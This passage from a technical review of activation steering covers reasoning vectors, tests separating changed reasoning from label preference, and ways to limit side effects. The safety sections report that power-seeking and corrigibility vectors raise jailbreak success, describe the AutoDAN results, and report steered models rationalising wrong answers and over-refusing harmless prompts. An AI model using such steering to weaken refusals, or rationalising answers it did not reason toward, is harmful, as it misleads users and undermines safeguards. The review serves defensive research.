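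The large gains on GSM8K come from making the models write out their working. Llama 3.1 8B's answers averaged 17 tokens without steering and 83 with it. Prompting for a chain of thought worked even better than steering in five of the six models, so steering mostly replaced an instruction a user could have given.

The trigger clearly carried over to the logic task, where five models improved, but not to the science questions in GPQA. The GPQA scores are hard to interpret because asking for a chain of thought in the prompt lowered them in all six models. For three of the models, the answers to that prompt averaged 495 to 510 tokens with little variation, which suggests a limit of about 512 tokens. Steering may have started reasoning that the limit then cut off.

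### Logic problems with changed content

Models often judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. For example, "All birds lay eggs; hens lay eggs; therefore hens are birds" is invalid, although its conclusion is correct. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports a method that makes models attend to the form of such arguments. The researchers paired each argument with a version that used letters instead of ordinary words. They trained a small network to predict an activation suited to the abstract form, and blended the prediction in:

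h' = (1 − α)h + α × prediction

The prediction depends on the input, so this isn't a fixed steering vector, and its success is little evidence of whether a single vector could do the same.

The researchers scored the models by accuracy × (1 − gap), where the gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments whose plausibility matches their validity and arguments where the two conflict. Across six models, the average score rose from 58.1 to 97.0 out of 100 in English. The networks were trained only on English, but the score also rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu it rose less, from 52.0 to 68.4.

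The method therefore handles new content and new languages. The results don't show whether it handles new forms of argument, because the 2,780 English examples use only 24 logical forms and the researchers held none of them out of training. Even on MMLU's formal logic questions, the method produced no general gain comparable to its improvement on these arguments.

Trained vectors have the best-supported gains on new problems within mathematics, followed by AdaRAS, which has modest gains across mathematics and programming. The reflection vector has worked in closely related models, but only on competition mathematics with a tight output limit. The gains in abstract logic are largest on the kinds of argument used in training. None of these experiments shows that a vector made from one kind of problem improves reasoning in general.

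## Whether steering changes the reasoning or only the answer

When steering changes a model's answer, it may have changed the reasoning, or it may only have raised the scores of the new answer's tokens. The difference matters for repairing faulty reasoning, because making one answer more likely helps only on questions where that answer is right. Researchers need tests other than accuracy on the target task to tell the two cases apart.

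### Changing what comes after the edit

Suppose a model keeps track of a switch that is currently on. The next instruction is either "leave it" or "flip it". A researcher edits the activations, hoping the model will treat the switch as off. The edit might only make the model more likely to write "off".

| Next instruction | No edit | Model treats the switch as off | Model is pushed to write "off" |
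|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | On | Off | Off |
| Flip it | Off | On | Off |

The most direct test is to vary the operation that follows the edit and check whether the answer changes as the edited value implies. Both kinds of edit produce "off" when the operation is "leave it", but when it is "flip it", only a model that works from the edited state answers "on".

Even when nobody knows how the model represents its intermediate state, researchers can gather evidence by steering on questions where the favoured answer is wrong. They can also steer only the reasoning or only the answer to find out where the vector has its effect.

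### A vector for one label

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* examines a steering vector that seemed to fix a gap in a model's logical reasoning. The model labels the relation between a premise and a hypothesis. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, and contradicts it if the two can't both be true. In the dataset, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice".

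Llama-3.2-1B answered "entailment" almost every time. It scored at least 99.7% on two rules where that was correct and 0% on two rules where the correct label was "contradiction". One of the 0% scores counts less against the model because the dataset's label is questionable. The dataset treats "Alice is next to Charlie" as contradicting "Alice is next to Bob" and "Bob is next to Charlie", but three people at a small table can all be next to one another.

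The researchers built a vector from contradiction questions by subtracting the average activation on failures from the average on successes. Every success ended in the label "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment". If an activation is the sum of a part for the question and a part for the label, the subtraction gives

(question + "contradiction") − (question + "entailment") = "contradiction" − "entailment"

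The part for the question cancels out, leaving a vector that pushes the model toward one label. With this vector applied only to contradiction questions, the model got all of them right.

The cross-rule transfer test applies the same vector to rules the model already handles well. If the vector repairs the reasoning, it should leave those answers unchanged. On 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the steered model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. In a similar test on ordinary sentences from MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, steering reduced accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4%.

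A small example shows how this happens. Each number is the score for "contradiction" minus the score for "entailment", so the model answers "contradiction" when it is positive.

| Correct label | No steering | Push of 2 | Push of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | −1 (wrong) | 1 (right) | 4 (right) |
| Entailment | −4 (right) | −2 (right) | 1 (wrong) |

A push of 5 corrects the answer to the contradiction question but makes the answer to the entailment question wrong, as in the experiment. With a push of 2, the model answers both correctly, even though the push still only favours one label. A vector that fails the test is therefore probably not a general repair, but passing doesn't rule out a well-tuned label preference.

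This limitation may apply to the experiment itself, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of weaker steering. The researchers write that no strength restored the contradiction answers without damaging the entailment answers. But their table lists 100% accuracy on the main dataset at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, and accuracy collapses only at 1.5, the strength they used for the test.

Steering different parts of the output separately gave clearer evidence. Steering only the label produced the full improvement on contradiction questions, while steering only the reasoning before it produced none. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the label's score without changing the activations gave the same accuracy as steering.

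One of those tests, on family relationships, shows that accuracy can be misleading. Llama scored 50% both before and after steering, but all 100 of its answers had changed from "entailment" to "contradiction".

A label preference doesn't explain every result in the paper. Steering took an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 0 to 100 correct answers on the same family test, whereas forcing a single label would have given 50, as it did in Llama. The researchers attribute the gain to the output format, since the unsteered model's answers were mostly unreadable. Steering may have helped the DeepSeek model state answers it could already work out.

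### Editing a value the model goes on to use

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a version of the switch test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state depends only on which moves occurred. The rest is a single bit that also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it. They used two sets of rules, Q8 and D8, named after the mathematical groups that define them.

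They found the directions in the activations that distinguish the two values of the bit. They then changed the bit's value in the layer 12 activations without changing the token in the text, which still showed the old value.

The researchers scored only cases where the two values led to different next states. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases under the Q8 rules and 91% under D8. After edits of the same kind in random directions, it did so in about 2% of cases.

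Two further controls make it unlikely that the edit simply supplied an answer:

- **A different next move.** With the edited state held fixed, the researchers changed the move that followed. The model's next state usually changed to match.
- **A conflicting continuation.** The researchers copied in an activation from another problem, where the same state had led to a different next value. The model followed the move in the current problem in 80% of cases under Q8 and 90% under D8, instead of reproducing what had come next in the other problem.

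The effect also lasted beyond one step. When the model wrote its own sequence of states, its final answer agreed with the edited value in 72% of cases under Q8 and 85% under D8. These figures cover only runs that were correct up to the edit, which made up 46% of runs under Q8 and 77% under D8.

This is strong evidence that changing an activation can change what a model computes from. But the effect depended on the model's training. The same edits didn't produce it in the original Qwen model or in a version fine-tuned only on final answers. In a Mistral model trained to write the intermediate states, agreement was 93% and 94%, even higher than in the Qwen model that showed the effect.

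The edit was also much more specific than ordinary steering, because it changed one known value at one token.

### Vectors far larger than natural changes

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, which other researchers had developed to make a model perform a task without telling it what the task is. A function vector combines the average outputs of a few influential attention heads on prompts that demonstrate the task.

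On the Q8 task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions the direct edit used. As in Venkatesh and Kurapath's work on non-identifiability, different changes inside the model produced similar outputs.

The researchers also had Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 8B translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples with their answers shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish word for "cat". A matching prompt had the correct pairs. The natural activation change is the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token. Steering would make this same change if it recreated the model's normal state for the task.

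The table shows how far each intervention shifted the log-probabilities from a wrong answer towards the right one. It gives each shift as a share of the gain from copying the last token's activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Change at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
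| Function vector at its effective size | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Another task's vector, same large size | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, same large size | 18% | −32% |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors of the natural size had almost no effect, and neither did the model's own activation from the correct prompt, so the large vectors did not work by recreating the model's normal activation at that layer.

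The vector's direction mattered in Llama, where only the Spanish vector had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, so the past-tense vector's success there is poor evidence that it contained anything about verbs.

Another experiment tested whether the model converts a steering vector into a lasting representation of the task. The researchers added the vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had converted it into such a representation, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network.

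The natural activation's failure is harder to interpret. The copy replaced only the last token's activation at one layer, so later layers could still use the shuffled examples held in the earlier tokens. The model may also normally store the task across several tokens and layers, in which case copying a single activation would not be enough.

The experiment covered only two combinations of model and task, each with one layer. The researchers chose them because steering worked well there, so the figures of 77 and 26 are not estimates of how large steering vectors usually are.

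*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) interprets function vectors more favourably. Some of them steered with more than 90% accuracy even though converting them directly into token scores gave incoherent words. The researchers conclude that function vectors carry instructions for a computation instead of pointing towards an answer. That is possible, but incoherent words at an early layer are weak evidence for it, since later layers could still turn the vector into a push towards particular tokens. Shih and colleagues found some sign of such a push when they reassigned the correct answer to a different arbitrary label and the steering effect did not move to the new label.

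### Reading correctness in ChainSearch

If a model's activations show whether its reasoning is going well, steering them in the "going well" direction might improve the answer. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* using ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines six numbers to reach a target.

For example, the numbers might be 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target 425. The model learns from worked solutions that include abandoned attempts. The solution to this problem starts with 6 × 75 = 450, returns to the original numbers after the word "BACK", and then reaches the target with 10 × 50 − 75. This puzzle is useful because a program can check after every step whether the target is still within reach.

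The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch, and it solved 71% of new problems. They trained linear probes to predict from its activations whether an attempt would end in a correct answer. They scored the probes by AUROC, the share of success-failure pairs in which a probe gives the success the higher score. For example, if two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

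The probes did better than chance early in an attempt and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. The researchers made steering vectors from the probes and from differences of means, and optimised others directly to make the correct final answer more likely. They tested 236 settings, varying the layer, token position, strength and number of attention heads.

No direction consistently improved the answers. In the main comparison of attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 problems. The difference-of-means direction corrected 5 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong, while the directly optimised direction corrected 5 and made 3 wrong. The probe direction, applied to all the available heads, corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. Steering more often during an attempt changed more answers, mainly for the worse.

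These numbers rule out a large benefit in the settings tested, but with 256 problems, a true gain of one or two percentage points would be hard to tell from chance. The search over steering strengths also used only 16 problems per setting, so it could easily have missed the best strength.

The direct optimisation only made the correct final answer more likely after the steps the model had already written, and didn't reward finding better steps. Sinii and colleagues' training rewarded whole solutions that ended in the right answer, and their vectors improved accuracy in mathematics. The failure in ChainSearch therefore doesn't show that a constant vector can never improve reasoning.

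### Why a readable signal may not be a usable lever

Moving the needle on a fuel gauge doesn't put fuel in the tank. A probe has the same limitation. It reads the activation h by calculating w·h, where w is its list of weights. Adding αw to the activation always raises the reading:

w·(h + αw) = w·h + α‖w‖²

The probe's reading goes up even if later layers do not respond to the change or respond harmfully. For small pushes, the effect on the model's output scores is about αJw, where J is the table of sensitivities introduced earlier. The probe's training does not ensure that this effect is useful.

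One reason is that near the end of a ChainSearch attempt, the model has already written its calculations, so the probe may be detecting a success or failure that is plain from the text. Adding the same signal at the start would not supply those calculations.

Different problems also need different corrections. In the example above, multiplying 10 by 50 is a good first step, but another problem might require adding 7 and 9, so no constant vector specifies the right next step for every problem. Refusal is easier to steer because the same response, declining to help, suits nearly any harmful request.

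The signal can also overlap with something the model needs. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of thought. A probe distinguished these failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, which is a weak signal because always choosing the more common kind would give 66.7%.

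Liu tried 29 steering settings and found no reliable improvement. The main method changed accuracy on 1,273 questions by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Steering still changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail. Removing the direction that signals these failures lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. The failure direction therefore seems to be involved in answering correctly too.

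The probe was still useful for deciding when to trust the model. When Liu kept only the 60% of answers with the highest probe scores, accuracy was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points. A small trained network that adjusted its edit to each activation also raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and breaking 104. This modest gain suggests that tailoring the edit to each question can improve accuracy where a constant vector cannot.

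*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that difference-of-means steering had no effect on concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the output scores. Steering therefore works most easily on directions that already make particular tokens more likely, and for those directions it is hardest to tell whether steering changed the reasoning or only the answer.

### Reasoning that fits the steered answer

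Steering can change both a model's written reasoning and its answer without the reasoning causing the new answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions with two possible answers. On most tasks, a probe predicted the model's final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning. The probe did worse on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most.

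The researchers then steered along the probe's direction while the model reasoned and answered. This often reversed a correct answer, and a judge model classified the reasoning that came with it. In a random sample of 200 such cases:

- 24% contained false claims that supported the wrong answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.
- 20% contained only true claims, but the answer didn't follow from them. One model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.
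- 54% had both faults.

The judge labeled the reasoning sound in the few remaining cases. When it classified the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time, so the shares are approximate.

The answer about limes changed despite the reasoning, which suggests that the vector affected the answer directly. The false claim about Messi could have caused the wrong answer, or the vector could have produced both. Cox and colleagues can't tell which, because they steered the answer tokens as well as the reasoning. Turning off the steering just before the answer would help separate the two explanations.

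Reasoning models can also argue for a decision that steering has changed. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B towards or away from using an external tool, with a vector built from activations recorded before any reasoning began. At the highest strengths, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. In one case, a user asked for a song when the only tool available controlled the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, but the steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

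Steering worked better when Qwen reasoned before answering. On one test, steering made the model use a tool in 62% of cases where it otherwise would not have, compared with 29% when it answered without reasoning. Steering may therefore work partly by changing the written reasoning, as it did when researchers steered a reasoning model away from refusing. But the comparison doesn't prove this, because a longer output also gives the vector more tokens to act on.

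### How far the results extend to large reasoning models

At any scale, two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and a vector made from successes and failures can encode the label if the two sets end in different labels. The percentages are much less likely than these lessons to hold for larger models, because the main label experiment used a one-billion-parameter model and the ChainSearch model is thousands of times smaller than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in most steering studies.

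The ChainSearch model also has only four layers, so little computation follows the steering that could make use of it. A larger model has more layers and may represent correctness differently. It can also write much longer solutions, which give steering more chances to change the steps and the model more chances to recover.

The few results from reasoning models are mixed. Cox and colleagues found that their method barely changed GPT-OSS-20B's answers, even on a task where the probe predicted those answers well. They suggest that reasoning models' answers depend more on what the models write. The tool experiments show that steering can still reverse simple decisions in such models. Neither result shows whether a vector can make a long solution more accurate.

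The gains in mathematics from trained vectors are the best evidence that steering can sometimes improve the reasoning as well as the answer. An opening word or a required format explains some of those gains, but probably not all of them. The researchers didn't edit an intermediate value and vary the next operation, so it is unclear whether the vectors changed the calculations themselves or habits such as writing out more steps.

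The state-editing test would be harder to run on a large reasoning model solving an ordinary problem. Shih and colleagues knew exactly which value to change and what should follow from it. In a long proof or program, researchers would first have to find where the model stores an intermediate result. The model could also reread the original value in its own text and go back to using it. Researchers could change the internal value of a number the model has just written and see whether the next line of the calculation uses the new value.

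## Methods for reducing side effects and testing for them

Researchers have tried to reduce the side effects of steering by changing the vector, steering only some inputs, adjusting the steering strength, and training the model to be robust to steering. They have tested these methods mostly on safety and general ability, and much less on output diversity or long reasoning.

### Removing part of the vector

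If a steering vector points partly against refusal, the simplest repair is to project that part out. With a refusal direction r of length one, the cleaned vector is

v* = v − (v·r)r

Suppose the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8) and the steering vector is v = (1, −2). Then v·r = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so steering with v also pushes the model away from refusal. Subtracting −1 times r from v gives v* = (1.6, −1.2), and v*·r = 0. The same operation can remove an unwanted topic from a vector.

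Li, Fastowski and colleagues tried projecting out the usual refusal direction, but this undid only a small part of the damage. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (August 2026), Li and Kasneci argue that a given vector doesn't necessarily weaken safety through this direction, and they report a way to learn a better direction to remove. Their optimiser searches for one whose removal makes refusal words such as "cannot" more likely on harmful requests. The steered model must still behave much as it did with the original vector, and it must not refuse more harmless requests. The optimiser gives each constraint more weight while the vector violates it and less once the vector complies.

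They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack, three of which were not used in training. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
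| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The cleaned vectors kept 88% of the intended effect in the larger Qwen model and slightly strengthened it in the other two. The main drawback was that Llama, at strength 1, refused 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points more harmless but alarming questions than it did with the original vectors, though its refusal rate did not rise above about the unsteered level.

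Attack success fell below the unsteered level in both Qwen models, so the method does more than undo the damage from steering. Its training objective rewards extra refusal, and subtracting a direction from a vector is the same as adding the opposite direction. The learned direction may therefore act partly as a safety vector of its own. The experiment shows that the loss of safety is largely avoidable, but it is weaker evidence that the loss came from one separable part of the original vector.

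Li and Kasneci also tried removing more than one direction from the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B. All changes in the table are relative to the unsteered model, and the behaviour score runs from 0 to 10.

| Directions removed | Attack success (points) | Target behaviour | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8.9 | +1.10 | +0.2 |
| 1 | −6.8 | +1.11 | +0.4 |
| 2 | −8.7 | +0.49 | +1.0 |
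| 4 | −6.8 | +0.96 | +0.6 |
| 8 | −6.0 | +0.95 | +0.4 |

Removing two directions made the model slightly safer but eliminated more than half of the intended effect. Removing four or eight gave no more safety than removing one and still weakened the behaviour. These results favour starting with one direction, but they come from a single vector in a single model. The effect also doesn't decline steadily as more directions are removed, so some of the differences may reflect how well each optimisation went.

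### Steering only some inputs

A vector can't harm answers that it never touches. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a refusal vector only when a prompt looks harmful. Their method, CAST, uses a second vector, called the condition vector, which comes from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts:

h' = h + g·αv

Here g is 1 if the similarity between the activation and the condition vector passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and whether harmful prompts lie above or below it. In one model, the method steered whenever the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. (Li and Kasneci also call their method CAST, but the two are unrelated.)

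With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful requests, up from 19.3%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Lee and colleagues took both the harmless training examples and the harmless test prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so their test couldn't show how the gate handles unfamiliar kinds of harmless prompt.

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that all three of their models scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems with CAST. Without steering, the models had solved 79% to 96% of the easier set. Sheng and colleagues attribute the failure to CAST's gate, which apparently mistook the problems for malicious prompts.

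AlphaSteer replaces the yes-or-no gate with a push calculated from the activation itself:

h' = h + αMPh

The matrix P keeps only the part of h in directions that harmless prompts hardly use, known as their null space. The matrix M, fitted on harmful prompts, maps what is left to the refusal vector. Suppose harmless prompts give activations such as (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0), whose third number is always 0. P then sets the first two numbers to 0, so a harmless activation becomes (0, 0, 0) and receives no push. A harmful activation of (2, 1, 4) becomes (0, 0, 4), which M can map to the refusal vector. Real activations use every direction at least a little, so Sheng and colleagues treat the least-used directions as empty, which makes the push on harmless prompts small but not exactly zero.

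The evaluation used 100 harmful questions under seven jailbreak attacks. The utility score averages results from two math tests, a test of general helpfulness, and the share of alarming-sounding but harmless questions the model answers.

| Steering | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks resisted | Llama: utility | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks resisted | Qwen: utility | Gemma 2 9B: attacks resisted | Gemma: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
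| None | 48.0% | 67.1 | 20.6% | 77.6 | 24.7% | 63.8 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0% | 29.1 | 100.0% | 19.7 | 99.4% | 2.4 |
| CAST | 80.6% | 30.2 | 67.3% | 30.1 | 73.0% | 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 67.3 | 97.3% | 75.9 | 98.2% | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the models' usefulness but protected them a little less. Its weakest result was on Llama, which resisted only 63% of attacks written in a cipher. The method uses a sample of harmless prompts to find activation directions that should not trigger steering, so it could still steer the model on a harmless prompt unlike those in the sample. Sheng and colleagues did not test it on reasoning models.

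Both methods protect responses to harmless prompts by barely steering them, but they do not protect the quality of the text where steering is active. This is enough for refusals, which can be short, but not for a vector meant to change the tone of every answer. A gate can also select prompts that the model is predicted to fail on, rather than harmful ones, as AdaRAS does for mathematics problems.

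### Adjusting the size of the push

A fixed strength can be too weak for one token and too strong for the next. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose the largest push that keeps the activation within the range the model normally shows when it displays the target behaviour:

α = the largest value for which d(h + αv) ≤ d₉₅

The Mahalanobis distance, d, measures how far an activation is from the centre of the activations on examples of the behaviour, in units of their natural spread. The distance that covers 95% of the examples is d₉₅. In one dimension, if the examples average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and d₉₅ is 2, activations may go up to 14. Steering then adds 9 to a token's activation of 5, and 1 to an activation of 13.

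In written answers from six models, the method converted an average of about 55% of the responses that had lacked the target behaviour, compared with 32% for CAA at strength 1. Both figures subtract any responses that lost the behaviour. Perplexity was slightly higher, at 4.8 compared with 4.3 for CAA. Part of the advantage may come from steering harder. In Gemma 2 2B, the method's average push was 1.5 to 4 times as large as CAA's, and CAA was tested only at strengths 1 and 1.5.

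Keeping activations in a normal range also doesn't guarantee good answers. When Vogels and colleagues tried to improve MMLU accuracy with the method, Qwen2.5-7B lost about half its correct answers, while CAA slightly improved its score. The distance check covers only the main axes of variation, about 40% of the variance, so an activation can pass the check and still be abnormal in other directions.

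Herbster and colleagues used two rules to steer only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary, such as the one between honest and dishonest activations. One rule moves each of these tokens to a fixed target. The other reflects the token across the boundary, so a token just short of the boundary hardly moves. The table shows where tokens end up along the steering direction if the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 3.

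| Starting position | Uniform push of 3 | Move to target | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 2.9 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

In conversations of five or ten turns, uniform steering, the fixed target and reflection all largely restored honesty or compassion despite system prompts to the contrary. The model repeated earlier sentences most often under uniform steering and least often under reflection. On MASK, a standard honesty benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.6% without steering, 81.2% with the fixed target and 75.5% with reflection.

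In Llama, honesty steering with the fixed target also lowered general ability. Activations from ordinary prompts lay near the boundary or on its dishonest side, so the rule pushed neutral tokens all the way to the target. Reflection preserved ability best but increased honesty somewhat less.

A gate can also vary the steering strength smoothly from token to token. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier at each layer on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, then multiplied the steering strength by the classifier's estimated probability that a token is toxic. For each method they compared, they chose the setting that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%. The table gives the remaining toxicity.

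| Steering | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with the per-token gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

The gate improved CAA in all three models. CAST could meet the MMLU limit in this comparison, so its collapse on mathematics isn't inevitable. AlphaSteer did worse than plain CAA in two models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suspect that its large matrix overfits when training examples are scarce. AlphaSteer was also being used outside refusal, its original task.

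Gating can prevent steering from disrupting unrelated prompts, but it doesn't repair the output when steering is active. In one demonstration, a model was steered away from the topic of bananas. Plain CAA continued "Once upon a time" with a remark about programming, while the gated version told an ordinary story about an old man. But when the prompt did mention bananas, the gated model wrote nonsense about someone living in a text file.

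### Imitating what a prompt does

A written prompt also changes a model's activations, often with less damage than a steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured the effect of a steering instruction by running the same answer through a model with and without it, then subtracting the activations token by token. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, the instruction changed activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others.

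They trained a replacement that reproduces this pattern:

h' = h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·z

The vector z sets the direction, and w and b determine the strength for each token. If w·h + b is −1, the method adds nothing to the token's activation, and if it is 2, the method adds 2αz. The strongest version steers at every layer. Training minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produced. In two of the three benchmarks, training used only coherent answers where the prompt had worked, with some exceptions where data was scarce.

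The table gives overall scores on AxBench, which run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Written prompt | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Imitation with constant strength, all layers | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Imitation with token-specific strength, all layers | 0.87 | 1.12 |

Imitation beat the prompt on both models. The steering methods compared by Yang and colleagues could not do this without larger side effects. Constant strengths did nearly as well, so most of the improvement over a difference of means came from training vectors at every layer to match the prompt. In the smaller model, imitation also made the answers noticeably less relevant than prompted ones.

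Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods on personality traits at the same coherence as prompting. Across three models, imitation scored 84 to 96 out of 100 for the trait, prompting 72 to 96, and difference of means 29 to 35. Prompting remained better for some formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them when prompted and at most 71.9% when steered. A single direction can't easily express an instruction such as "write three sections", where the number changes between requests.

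The method needs a prompt that already works, so its practical value is that its strength can be adjusted and that it can be combined with the prompt. Adding steering to the prompt raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy on the formatting instructions from 72.5% to 89.8% but slightly reduced coherence. The three benchmarks didn't test jailbreaks or mathematics. A vector that imitates a prompt may also reproduce the prompt's side effects.

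### Training the model to tolerate steering

An early approach changed the model instead of the push. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, introduced KL-then-steer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary questions while adding random samples from a collection of steering vectors. The training penalised any difference between the steered model's next-token probabilities, p, and those of the original unsteered model, q:

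KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over all tokens. It is 0 if the two distributions agree, and about 0.51 if the original model gives two tokens 90% and 10% while the steered model gives them 50% each. Almost all the training questions were harmless, so the model learned to ignore steering on such questions but still responded to it on jailbreak prompts.

In the table, a negative strength makes the model more cautious, and GPT-4 scored helpfulness out of 10.

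| Model | Strength | Jailbreaks that succeed | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 6.05 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.5 | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.75 | 17.6% | 5.17 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 0 | 14.3% | 6.43 |
| Safety fine-tuning and KL-then-steer | −0.125 | 13.5% | 6.30 |

KL-then-steer training removed most of the loss of helpfulness at a steering multiplier of −0.5, but only about a quarter of it at −0.75. The safety benefit was small. Stickland and colleagues report that their best combination prevented 44% of jailbreaks, but the figures in their table show a reduction of about a third, and safety fine-tuning alone achieved most of that. Leaving the model unchanged and using a separate safety classifier to select which prompts to steer worked about as well as KL-then-steer.

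The later methods described above leave the weights unchanged, but several similarly penalise the intervention for changing harmless behaviour. AlphaSteer restricts the intervention to directions that harmless prompts hardly use, Li and Kasneci limit false refusals, and one version of the per-token gate is trained with a penalty on changes to neutral sentences.

### A test protocol

These remedies can't be ranked from their published results, because the tests differ and each study measured only some side effects. The following protocol would make results easier to compare. Each step tests for a failure seen in earlier experiments and should be run on the whole system, including any gate. Forecasts of side effects can help researchers decide what to test first.

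1. **Compare steering with a good prompt.** A weak prompt makes steering look better than it is. Stickland and colleagues' cautious system prompts cut helpfulness from 6.53 to between 3.5 and 4.5 because the model refused too many harmless requests. Researchers should choose the best of several prompts on separate questions, and also test the prompt and the vector together.

2. **Add random vectors of equal size.** They should go into the same layers and tokens as the real vector. If they cause the same damage, the size of the push is responsible, not its direction. With a gated method, the gate should stay the same and only the vector should change.

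3. **Try several strengths in both directions.** A weak effect can mean too little steering or text that has already collapsed. Methods should then be compared at the same permitted loss of ability, as Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did. The prompts used to choose the strength shouldn't appear in the final test.

4. **Use ordinary and adversarial safety prompts.** With Li and Kasneci's original vectors at strength −1, Llama's attack success rate fell by 0.4 points on plain harmful requests but rose by 12.7 under an automated attack called AutoDAN. The test also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous. When the researchers dropped both limits from their method, the corrigibility vector no longer raised attack success in Llama, but false refusals rose by 50 points.

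5. **Measure variety across many outputs.** Perplexity and coherence scores miss a loss of variety between answers. Researchers should collect repeated answers to one prompt as well as answers to many prompts, cut them to equal length, and compare both wording and meaning. Herbster and colleagues measured repetition within a conversation, which is useful but doesn't cover this case.

6. **Test written reasoning on new problem types.** The problems should differ from those used to make the vector, tune its strength or train a gate. CAST's failure on mathematics shows how much a test with familiar prompts can miss. The results should also list unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

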